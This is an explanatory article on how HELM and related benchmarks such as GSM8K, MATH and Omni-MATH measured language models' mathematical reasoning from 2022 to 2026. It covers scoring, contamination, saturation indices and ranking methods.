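# Mathematical reasoning as a weakness of language models in HELM and other evaluations

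## What HELM measures and how language models are tested on mathematics

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) is a suite of tests for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published it in November 2022, after testing 30 models on the same questions under the same conditions. Nearly all of them did badly at school mathematics. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reported that the best model correctly answered 52.1% of a set of word problems for children, the next best answered 35.0%, and no other model answered more than 16%.

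That weakness was large, and the strongest models have since overcome it on the tests that showed it. In early 2025, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues) reported only two errors by OpenAI's o1 on 274 problems from the same set, and models have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. It is harder to tell whether some narrower weakness remains, and the answer depends on what a test score measures.

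### HELM's three parts and three aims

A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it with more text, the completion. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the prompt is "A helm is a" and the completion begins "wheel for steering a ship". The model produces the completion one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Unless its developers have connected it to a calculator, a model answers a mathematical question such as 21 × 7 by the same procedure it uses to finish a sentence.

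HELM treats the model as a black box, with text going in and text and probabilities coming out. This allowed the Stanford team to test models whose developers keep the internals secret. Three things surround the box:

- A **scenario** is a task with its test questions and reference answers. One of HELM's scenarios is a multiple-choice anatomy exam, in which each question comes with four possible answers and a label on the correct one.
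- **Adaptation** is the procedure, usually a prompt, that gets a general model to attempt the scenario. HELM uses few-shot prompting, which means placing a handful of solved examples (normally five) before the test question. The examples indicate what an answer should look like, and the model itself does not change.
- A **metric** turns the completions into a number. The simplest is exact match, which scores an answer as correct only if it equals the reference after light clean-up.

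One of Liang and colleagues' three aims in building the suite was to cover a broad range and state the gaps. They mapped the possible scenarios and metrics before choosing among them, so that readers can see what they left out. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee name some of the omissions from the first version: languages other than English, newer uses such as copywriting, and any measure of how people and models work together.

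HELM measures more than accuracy. It has seven categories of metric for each of 16 core scenarios, including calibration (whether the probabilities a model gives match how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typing errors, and the toxicity of the output. The team measured 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric category.

HELM's last aim was to test every model under the same conditions. Before HELM, developers largely chose their own tests, and the average model had published results on 17.9% of the core scenarios. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test datasets in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%, which took about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of GPU time.

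HELM's mathematics tests belong to a set of 26 scenarios that target particular skills and risks. These are separate from the 16 core scenarios, so a model's standing on the core scenarios in 2022 did not reflect its mathematics results. HELM also uses a common prompt across models, which is rarely the best prompt for each one. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose simple, generic prompts and expected more sophisticated ones to give stronger results. HELM scores therefore allow a fair comparison between models, but they aren't an upper limit on what any of them could do.

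### GSM8K and MATH

HELM took its two best-known mathematics tests from datasets that other researchers had released in 2021. One of them, OpenAI's GSM8K, contains 8,500 grade-school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) divides them into 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Freelance contractors wrote the first thousand problems, and the data-labelling company Surge AI helped expand the collection. Writers could draw on seed questions generated by GPT-3. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and requires nothing beyond early algebra. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them.

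To check the answers, a different worker re-solved each problem, and the team repaired or discarded any on which the answers differed. In a second round on a smaller sample, the answers still differed on 1.7% of problems, which Cobbe and colleagues took as their estimate of the share with serious faults. One of the three sample problems printed in the paper has a wrong reference answer. In it, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda, or 36 cans. Of the six people at her party, three drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 cans, so 14 are left. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to the total drunk and arrives at 11, so exact-match scoring against it would mark the correct answer wrong.

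MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, with 5,000 of them kept for testing. The problems cover seven subjects (prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus) and five levels of difficulty. Level 1 problems are typical of the opening questions in a contest for younger pupils, and level 5 problems are typical of the AIME, an invitational exam for strong competitors. In one sample problem, Tom owns six marbles, of which three are yellow and look the same, while the others are red, green and blue. The task is to find how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because two yellows make one pair and two different colours make six.

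Every reference solution in MATH puts its final answer in a box. A program compares the model's boxed answer with the reference answer, ignoring spaces and units and treating common equivalents such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 randomly chosen problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics got 8 right (40%). Three others got 13, 14 and 15. Two competition veterans got 18 (90%), one of them a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad whose only mistakes were arithmetic slips. These scores give a useful sense of the difficulty, but they are weak evidence for a "human baseline" because there are only one or two people at each level of skill and a single question moves a score by five points. The language models in the same paper, versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, scored between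 3.0% and 6.9%.

### One problem from prompt to mark

The following prompt adapts two problems from Cobbe and colleagues. It has one solved example where HELM would normally have five.

> Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Four batches of two dozen are 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. Each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. The answer is 6.
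>
> A kennel keeps three German Shepherds and two bulldogs. A German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a bulldog eats 3. How many kilograms does the kennel need for a week?

The prompt stops there, and a model that follows the pattern of the example will continue with a worked solution. A correct completion would be: "The German Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6. Together they eat 15 + 6 = 21 kilograms a day. A week takes 21 × 7 = 147. The answer is 147." Everything before the last sentence is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including these steps, so it can use the 21 it has already written when it has to multiply by 7. The marking program then extracts 147, finds that it equals the reference answer and records a 1. A wrong answer scores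 0, and a model's accuracy is its average score over the whole test.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues published their own models' answers to the kennel problem. A 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which they had trained further on GSM8K, multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7, added the results and gave 56. The arithmetic was correct, but the number of dogs was wrong. Exact match scores this answer zero, the same as a blank page. It also gives full marks to solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

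Scores can also depend on the format of the answer. In *MATH Level 5*, which the research group Epoch AI built from the 1,324 hardest test questions in MATH, a model gets no points unless its answer follows a prescribed form. Epoch AI then grades the answers in three ways: by comparing strings of characters, with algebra software that can recognise 5/2 and 2.5 as equal, and with a model judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct.

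### Contamination and saturation

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, can make a high score hard to interpret. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. GSM8K and MATH are both public, and many of the MATH problems were on a competition website before the dataset existed, so any model trained on large amounts of web text seems likely to have seen some of them. Contamination can also be deliberate. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) built "cheating" models by training them on the test sets of HELM Lite, a smaller, later edition of HELM that includes both datasets. Accidental contamination is difficult for outsiders to measure because they usually can't inspect the training data. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they had only a limited understanding of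 how much contamination affected the models in HELM.

Saturation is the state of a test on which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, split this into two conditions: the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the test's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call the test stagnated. They measure the crowding at the top with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

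$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and $n$ is the number of questions. If the top five models score between 95% and 97% on a test of 1,000 questions, the index is about 0.85, which Akhtar and colleagues label high.

The index can be high even when all the scores are low. The five best results in the original MATH paper lie between 5.4% and 6.9% on 5,000 questions, and they give an index of 0.87. The formula detects only how close together the top scores are, so one has to look at the scores themselves to tell whether models have mastered a test or all do badly on it. The use of $\sqrt{n}$ is also a judgement call, which Akhtar and colleagues made to stop very large tests from dominating. With $n$ instead, the index for the 95–97% example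 drops from 0.85 to about 0.005. Across their 60 benchmarks, this change barely affected the ranking (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. Their headline count, that 29 of the 60 show high or very high saturation, is therefore fairly sensitive to this choice.

For GSM8K and MATH, the conclusion does not depend on the index, because scores are near the top. Vendrow and colleagues put the best results on both above 90% by early 2025, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces the climb from 2020. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark. Some developers have stopped reporting these tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score for MATH-500, a 500-question sample of MATH. Such omissions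 are weak evidence, since a developer may drop a test because of cost or marketing. Results on comparable problems are stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page lists a score of 91% for that model, released in August 2025, on a mock version of the AIME, the exam that supplied many of the hardest questions in MATH. The best score by any model on the mock exam is 100%.

### Three meanings of "weak at mathematics"

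People who call language models weak at mathematics may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to the others.

**Absolute weakness** is a low score on mathematics, whatever the model scores elsewhere. A single test can establish it, given some standard for what counts as low. On GSM8K, 16% is poor if a good middle school student should solve every problem. The standard for MATH is less clear, since 50% would be higher than one of the six students' scores and lower than the other five. A high score on a sound test refutes the claim of absolute weakness for problems of that kind and difficulty, unless contamination explains the score.

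**Relative weakness** is a mathematics result that is poor compared with the same model's results on other tasks. To show it, one needs those other results and a way to put them on a common scale. Raw percentages won't do, because random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options and almost nothing on GSM8K. Hendrycks and colleagues made a claim of this sort in 2021, when they observed that larger models were solving most other text-based tasks but not MATH. A relative weakness can persist while every score rises, and it can also reverse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) sets the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 mathematical olympiad beside a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. (This compares the best result on each task, so it is suggestive about the field and does not give the profile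 of one model.)

**Unreliability** is failure on some problems that are no harder than ones the model solves. An average score cannot reveal it. A model with 95% on GSM8K might be losing marks only on faulty questions, or it might be getting one sound question in twenty wrong. Vendrow and colleagues set out to tell these cases apart. They gave 300 GSM8K questions to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They threw out 26 as badly written and corrected one reference answer. On the 274 that remained, none of the 24 models they tested was perfect, and the number of errors ran from 1 to 19. (The method would overlook a faulty question on which every model happened to agree with the reference, so the cleaning may be incomplete.)

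Some failures followed a pattern. When asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 students, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly found 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then rounded up to 738 as though there were a remainder. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Epoch AI likewise attributes the remaining shortfall of 2025's public models on harder competition problems to a lack of reliability. Those models scored above 95% on problems up to level 5 of its difficulty scale, while GPT-5 scored above 67% at levels 6 and 7.

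## What HELM found about mathematics in 2022

Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios, 16 core and 26 targeted. The models ranged from 350 million to 530 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Ten were free to download, 17 were available through limited access, and Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA gave the team access to three private models. The team completed 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. That is far more than the 1,260 possible pairs of model and scenario, partly because the team repeated its evaluations three times with different solved examples in the prompt.

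Two OpenAI models stand out in the mathematics results. One of them, code-davinci-002, was a model for writing computer code. The other, text-davinci-002, was a general text model with instruction tuning, which is further training that makes a model follow requests, often using human feedback. (The first version of the paper has them as "Codex davinci v2" and "InstructGPT davinci v2". Liang and colleagues switched to OpenAI's own names in a later version.)

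In each run, the same solved examples came before every test question. There were usually five, but MATH had eight and a bracket-matching task had two. Each GSM8K example included a full chain of thought. GSM8K's reference solutions contain marks that let a program do each calculation for the model, but HELM did not use this aid, so the models had to do their own arithmetic.

### Where mathematics sat in HELM

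The core scenarios cover six tasks that people might use a model for: question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and other text classification. The team prioritised these because progress on them could be directly useful to society. Mathematics was among the targeted evaluations. Liang and colleagues noted that "core" meant only that they had measured a scenario with the whole range of metrics, not that it was more fundamental.

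The placement still limits what we can learn about mathematics from HELM. Liang and colleagues discuss only accuracy for GSM8K and MATH, whereas for sentiment analysis they also discuss how far typing errors lower each model's score and whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

HELM's headline ranking uses the mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over only the core scenarios. On accuracy, text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons. TNLG v2, the 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, came second, and Anthropic's model, a tenth of the size, came third. Neither TNLG v2 nor Anthropic's model scored above 16% on GSM8K. The best model at mathematics, code-davinci-002, is not in the ranking because the team did not run the two code models on the core scenarios.

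### Reasoning primitives and realistic tasks

Liang and colleagues divided reasoning into primitives, which they tested with artificial puzzles, and realistic tasks that need several primitives at once. There are four kinds of primitive:

- **Rule matching and substitution.** The model sees a list of patterns such as A + A − B and has to pick the one that fits "beach + beach − pear". In a companion task it gets the pattern and the words and has to write out the result. The conclusion is already contained in what the model has been given.
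- **Rule induction.** The model sees two strings that come from the same hidden rule and has to work out the rule. A numerical version gives a few inputs and outputs and asks for the output of a new input. Here the conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since more than one rule could fit.
- **Nested brackets.** The model sees a long string of round, square and curly brackets and has to close the ones that are still open, in the right order. After "( [ { }" the answer is "] )". The real strings are 52 to 100 characters long, and one wrong bracket makes the whole answer wrong.
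- **State tracking.** The model reads a short story in which people move around a house and carry things. If Sandra picks up the apple and goes back to the kitchen, the apple is in the kitchen.

One puzzle has five rules about cows, written in plain English, including that a weak cow is small, a hot cow is purple and an old cow is cold. Given that a certain cow is smart and hot, the model has to infer that it is purple.

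The example is deliberately odd, so that nothing a model has read about real cows would lead it to this answer. It has to find the rule whose condition holds and apply it. The sentences are also short and follow fixed templates, so understanding them takes little language skill. A wrong answer to a school word problem might come from a missing fact or a difficult paragraph, but a failure here can't.

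The separation is not perfect, because the medium and hard versions of the puzzle require some knowledge of what words mean. In the medium version, a rule may be about animals when the fact is about a dog. In the hard version, a rule may use the word "cold" when the fact uses "frigid".

The realistic tasks cover five areas. The mathematics tasks are GSM8K and MATH. For code, the model writes short programs or solves problems from programming contests. For law, it decides which of two court rulings better supports an argument. For logic, it answers questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), such as which children can share a locker under a list of conditions. For structured data, it decides whether two database rows describe the same thing or fills in a missing entry, such as the city in a row that has a telephone number with an area code.

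### The scores

The table sets GSM8K beside three of the artificial tasks, using the accuracies that Liang and colleagues give in their paper.

| Scenario | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.1% | 35.0% | 16% or less |
| Rules in natural language (the cow puzzle) | 72.7% | 65.1% | 29.4% (OPT, 175B) |
| Rules in abstract symbols | 55.0% | 47.3% | 40% or less |
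| Nested brackets | 80.2% | 59.4% | 78.4% (TNLG v2) |

On GSM8K, 28 of the 30 models failed at least 84% of the problems, a severe absolute weakness on a test at middle school level. Chance can't explain the 17-point gap between the two leading models. HELM used up to 1,000 questions per scenario, which gives each of their scores a standard error of about 1.5 points.

HELM scores the cow puzzle by the overlap between the attributes in the model's answer and the correct ones. A partly correct answer earns partial credit, so the 72.7% on this task is not directly comparable with the 52.1% on GSM8K. The paper gives two figures for code-davinci-002 on the puzzle, 72.7% in the summary of findings and 67.3% in the detailed results. Both are more than twice the score of OPT, Meta's 175-billion-parameter model.

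Liang and colleagues observed that models reasoned most accurately on structured data, where matching patterns and sorting items into classes is mostly enough. Models were relatively inaccurate on tasks that needed abstraction, algebra, logic or a chain of inferences. They concluded that text-davinci-002 and especially code-davinci-002 had "very strong reasoning capabilities". That makes sense in comparison with the other 28 models, but it seems a generous description of a model that got nearly half of a set of children's word problems wrong.

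On MATH the two OpenAI models led in the same way. *StarCoder* (2023), the technical report on an open code model of that name, lists HELM's reasoning scores as they stood on 1 May 2023, for the largest or newest model in each of several families. By then code-davinci-002 had 41.0% on MATH, or 43.3% when the solved examples included their working. That is close to the 40% of the student who disliked mathematics in the small human comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues. A newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had 39.0%, and none of the other 14 models in the list got above 15.1%. (These figures come from a later release of HELM than the paper. The GSM8K score of code-davinci-002 had also moved, from 52.1% to 56.8%.)

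A few of the low MATH scores are odd. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored 14.1% on MATH but only 5.3% on GSM8K, although MATH is much harder. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers. A score in the low teens is not good evidence that a model could do competition mathematics.

### What the primitives say about the failure

The models may have failed at word problems because they lacked one of the primitives HELM tested. Results on the cow puzzle fit this explanation, since the only two models above 30% on it in the May 2023 list were also the only two above 14% on GSM8K. A model that could not apply one stated rule to one stated fact was unlikely to manage several steps of arithmetic in a row, which suggests that the trouble with GSM8K went beyond calculation.

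The evidence is thin, though, because both of the successful models came from OpenAI and may have shared other advantages. Bommasani and colleagues said they did not know how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, the predecessor of one of them.

The bracket results, however, clearly show that keeping track of nested structure was not enough for word problems. GPT-NeoX closed 74.7% of the bracket strings correctly but scored 5.3% on GSM8K. StarCoder's base model had the highest bracket score in the list, 85.4%, but scored 8.4% on GSM8K. The result was similar for StarCoder's base model on abstract symbols, where it scored 44.0%, not far below text-davinci-003 at 50.2%.

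Liang and colleagues also concluded more broadly that code models consistently did better than text models at reasoning. For mathematics, this rests almost entirely on one strong model, code-davinci-002, which is limited evidence for a general effect of code. The only other code model in the survey, the smaller code-cushman-001, scored 4.9% on GSM8K and 16.4% on the cow puzzle in the May 2023 list, no better than many text models.

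### Mathematics compared with other tasks

HELM is well suited to testing for a relative weakness, since the same models took all the tests. The raw scores first need an adjustment for guessing, and a simple one is

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

which gives 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The next table applies it to text-davinci-002 and to OPT (175B). The sentiment task asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the commonsense task asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, and the toxicity task asks whether an online comment is toxic. OPT's score on GSM8K comes from the May 2023 list in *StarCoder* and the other scores from Liang and colleagues.

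| Task | Chance | text-davinci-002 | Adjusted | OPT (175B) | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 50% | about 95% | 0.90 | about 95% | 0.90 |
| Commonsense (HellaSwag) | 25% | 81.5% | 0.75 | 79.1% | 0.72 |
| Cow puzzle | near 0 | 65.1% | 0.65 | 29.4% | 0.29 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | near 0 | 35.0% | 0.35 | 4.0% | 0.04 |
| Toxicity (CivilComments) | 50% | 66.8% | 0.34 | 50.2% | 0.00 |

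In that comparison, both models did much worse on school mathematics than on sentiment or commonsense tasks, but the drop was far larger for OPT. The two models scored almost the same on sentiment and commonsense, so testing them only on film reviews would not have revealed their difference in mathematics.

Compared with its results on other question-answering tasks, though, text-davinci-002's weakness at mathematics was not exceptional. It scored 57.0%, or 0.43 after the adjustment, on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. It scored 38.9% on factual questions without a passage to consult, and 38.5% on a test of single facts from Wikipedia. It was the most accurate model on all three, so the best general model of 2022 was about as good at children's word problems as at recalling facts.

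Toxicity detection was as bad or worse. Only four models scored above 60%, and the rest scored 55% or lower, where random guessing would score 50%. OPT, one of the more accurate models overall, did no better than chance.

Models did similarly poorly on the LSAT puzzles. Each question has five options, so guessing earns 20%, and most models scored about that. The highest score in the May 2023 list was 23.3%, from text-davinci-003. With only 230 questions, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so this score is not clearly better than guessing. The same model solved 50.6% of GSM8K. The strongest text model in that list was worst at logic puzzles and did much better at school mathematics.

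code-davinci-002 cannot be compared in this way on sentiment or ordinary question answering. Within the reasoning tasks, it found GSM8K harder than the cow puzzle or the brackets, and programming contests harder still, fully solving about 10% of those problems. Its recorded 0% on the LSAT and legal scenarios is not a real result. *StarCoder* attributes both code models' missing scores to runtime errors in HELM's logs, which occurred when the software could not match the model's output to any of the options.

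The adjustment corrects for guessing but not for difficulty. People also find film reviews easy and LSAT puzzles hard, so a low score on the puzzles is less surprising. GSM8K is unusual because 28 models did so badly on problems that are easy for an educated adult. Much of mathematics' reputation as the weak point of language models probably comes from this contrast with people, since the contrast with the models' other scores is less consistent.

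### Missing models, contamination and prompts

The survey left out several of the strongest models. Google and DeepMind did not give the team access to PaLM, LaMDA, Gopher or Chinchilla, and Liang and colleagues expected some of these to be quite accurate. Meta released Galactica too late to be included. The finding that only two of the 30 models tested passed 16% on GSM8K may therefore understate what the best models could do in November 2022.

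Contamination would raise scores, so it cannot explain why most models failed, but it might explain part of the lead of the two that did better. OpenAI built both of them and had also published GSM8K on the code-hosting site GitHub. The HELM team could flag contamination only where a developer had disclosed it, and had good information about the training data of only a few open models, such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX. HELM's results cannot show whether the test questions were in the training data.

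Using one prompt style is the most serious limitation for the weaker models. When the team varied the format on a question-answering task, BLOOM's score fell from about 60% to 8.5%. The format could also change how models ranked. On a set of elementary science questions, OPT (58.6%) and Anthropic's model (55.8%) were nearly equal when the team scored each option separately, but OPT scored 30.9% and Anthropic's model 69.6% when the prompt listed all the options together. The choice of solved examples usually mattered less. For 24 of the 28 models on the core scenarios, the median difference between the best and worst of the three sets of examples was under three points.

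Some models were also poorly suited to the procedure. Google's T5 was not designed to learn from examples in a prompt, and both T5 and UL2, another Google model, could take in only 512 tokens, so the prompt may not have had room for all the worked examples. Both scored exactly 0 on MATH in the May 2023 list. GLM, a 130-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University, also scored 0, but reached 5.9% when the examples included their working. The model from the Russian company Yandex scored 2.3% on the LSAT puzzles, where random guessing would have scored 20%. Scores that low suggest that the models often failed to answer in the format the marking program expected, which makes it hard to tell how much mathematics or logic they could do.

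## Mathematics in HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities, 2023 to 2026

In the 2022 survey, mathematics results did not affect a model's place in HELM's headline ranking. They began to count in December 2023, when Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released HELM Lite, a smaller edition with GSM8K and MATH among its main scenarios. HELM Capabilities, released in March 2025, used olympiad problems instead.

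### GSM8K and MATH in HELM Lite

In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues called the original suite "quite heavyweight" and cut most of its measurements other than accuracy. They dropped the tests that used inputs with typing errors because robustness had largely correlated with accuracy, and dropped calibration because many newer models no longer gave outsiders access to their probabilities. They also ran each test with one set of solved examples instead of the three used in the 2022 survey, and accepted that single results would be noisier.

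The savings let the team add tests of law, medicine and translation. HELM Lite has ten scenarios, counting separately the versions of a question-answering test with and without a passage to consult. For two of the ten, GSM8K and MATH, the prompt includes five solved examples, or as many as fit, and the model writes a chain of thought before its answer. As in 2022, the team used at most 1,000 questions per scenario.

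The launch list has 31 models from 11 developers. It includes text-davinci-002, which came second on GSM8K in 2022, but not code-davinci-002, which came first. GPT-4 led the overall ranking. It also held first place in Epoch AI's broader index of general capability for about a year after its release in March 2023.

The newer GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4, which Liang and colleagues attributed to poorer instruction following. HELM Lite marks correct answers in the wrong format as wrong, so part of the gap may reflect formatting more than skill at the tasks.

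In October 2024, version 1.9.0 of HELM Lite still included both mathematics tests (Stanford CRFM, 2024). The tests were three years old by then and close to saturation.

### How mean win rate can hide a low mathematics score

HELM Lite ranks models by mean win rate, as the 2022 survey did. For a model $m$, with $M$ models and $S$ scenarios in the comparison, it is

$$\text{mean win rate}(m) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\text{number of models that } m \text{ beats on scenario } s}{M-1}$$

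Suppose three invented models take a reading test and a mathematics test.

| Model | Reading | Mathematics | Models beaten at reading | Models beaten at mathematics | Mean win rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 20% | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.75 | 51% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 | 75% |
| C | 81% | 15% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.25 | 48% |

Model A ranks first although it fails four in five mathematics problems. Mean win rate ignores the size of each win, so A's two-point lead over B in reading counts as much as B's fifty-point lead in mathematics. A reader who saw only the mean win rates could not tell that A was bad at mathematics or that B was much better at it.

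The ranking also depends on including C. Without it, A and B would each win one test and tie at 0.50. A developer could therefore improve the rank of its best model by entering weaker models that beat a rival on some tests. Small score changes can also have large effects. If B's reading score rose from 80% to 83%, its mean win rate would double to 1.00 and A's would fall to 0.50.

Liang and colleagues reasonably chose mean win rate, which uses only the order of the models on each test, because a plain average of HELM Lite's scores would be hard to interpret. The benchmark scores translation by overlap with a reference translation and mathematics by whether the final answer is right. The researchers acknowledged that a mean win rate has no meaning apart from the particular set of models being compared.

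Two of the ten scenarios tested mathematics, so a model that came last on both and first on the other eight would still have a mean win rate of 0.80. Mathematics therefore had some influence on the ranking, but a model could rank high without being competent at it. Mean win rate also becomes more sensitive to luck as scores approach the maximum. A model with 951 correct answers out of 1,000 gets a full win over one with 950.

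### Abstract algebra and the gap between HELM's scores and developers' own

HELM Lite contains a little more mathematics inside MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. To save money, HELM Lite uses only five of MMLU's 57 subjects, including abstract algebra, the study of structures such as groups and rings. Weakness in abstract algebra therefore lowers a model's MMLU score, which most readers would take as a measure of general knowledge.

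A separate leaderboard, HELM MMLU, covers all 57 subjects and gives a better idea of how far to trust the scores that developers publish. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, ran 25 models with standard prompts in 2024 and compared the results with the developers' own figures. HELM's score was lower for 12 models and higher for 13, which looks like noise. The pattern is clearer if one separates the models by whether anyone can download them:

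| Models | Number | Average difference (HELM minus developer) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (Claude, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-4, PaLM 2) | 8 | −3.1 points | −5.0 to −1.4 |
| Downloadable (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and others) | 17 | +0.5 points | −3.5 to +1.8 |

All eight closed models scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported. The developers may have chosen prompts that raised their models' scores, or HELM's standard prompt may have suited these models badly. Both probably contributed. Mai and Liang had trouble prompting Claude 3, which answered in whole sentences until they told it to give a single letter.

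The comparison concerns MMLU, but the same caution applies to mathematics. Liang and colleagues noted that some HELM Lite scores were lower than developers' figures, and that developers sometimes use methods such as self-consistency, in which a model answers a question several times and its most common answer is scored. A HELM Lite score a few points below the developer's is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad at mathematics.

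### Why HELM Capabilities uses Omni-MATH

Stanford CRFM announced HELM Capabilities on 20 March 2025. The team chose one scenario for each of five capabilities, preferring tests that were recent, clear, widely adopted, reproducible and not yet saturated. GSM8K and MATH were poor candidates by 2025. The team chose Omni-MATH for mathematics. Other researchers had released this set of 4,428 problems, at about the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, in October 2024.

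| Scenario | Capability | Questions used | Scoring | Best model at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 1,000 of about 12,000 | Multiple choice | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| GPQA | Graduate-level reasoning | 448 | Multiple choice | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | Automatic script | Palmyra-X-004 |
| WildBench | Dialogue | 1,000 of 1,024 | Model judges | DeepSeek v3 |
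| Omni-MATH | Mathematical reasoning | 1,000 of 4,428 | Model judges | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

One Omni-MATH problem shows how much harder the questions had become. It concerns an $n \times n$ grid filled with numbers. An entry is a row record if no entry to its left in the same row is larger, and a column record if no entry above it in the same column is larger. Every entry must be a record of at least one kind, no row may contain more than $m$ row records, and no column may contain more than $m$ column records. The task is to find the smallest $m$ for which such a grid exists.

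For a two-by-two grid, the answer is 2. If $m$ were 1, the only row record in each row would be its first entry, and the only column record in each column would be its top entry. The bottom-right entry would then be neither, which breaks the rule. But the problem asks for a formula that holds for every $n$, and the reference answer is

$$m = 1 + \left\lceil \frac{n}{2} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a ten-by-ten grid this gives 6. Working out a few small cases might suggest the formula but would not prove it. Omni-MATH's scoring does not ask for a proof, since the model judges compare only the final answer with the reference.

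The new test also changes what a low score means. Unlike GSM8K, Omni-MATH is too hard for most educated adults, so a model that solves a third of it is not weak at mathematics by ordinary human standards. HELM's results on the two tests do not form a single trend.

### Mathematics in the launch results

HELM Capabilities ranks models by their mean score over the five scenarios, with WildBench's 1-to-10 ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. CRFM said it abandoned mean win rate because it depends on which models are compared and because a small change in a score can reverse a ranking. Both problems appear in the three-model example above, where B ranks first by mean score.

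The change immediately mattered for mathematics. Of the 22 models at launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first with a mean score of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.674 and DeepSeek v3 at 0.665. CRFM attributed Gemini's position mainly to its high Omni-MATH score, and the model did not lead on any of the other four scenarios. Under mean win rate, the size of its lead in mathematics would not have affected its ranking.

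The launch results are good evidence that Gemini and Claude were close overall, but much weaker evidence about which was better. Gemini's first-place lead of 0.005 in the mean of five scores equals 2.5 points on one score, so it would have tied with Claude if it had solved about 25 fewer of the 1,000 Omni-MATH problems. The standard error of a single score on 1,000 questions can be as large as 1.6 points, and it can be larger on GPQA, which has fewer than half as many questions.

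CRFM noted that surprisingly low Omni-MATH results pulled down the overall ranks of two other models, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version). GPT-4o in particular tended to make errors of calculation or logic. The Omni-MATH paper had reported a similar shortfall, so HELM's set-up is unlikely to be the cause.

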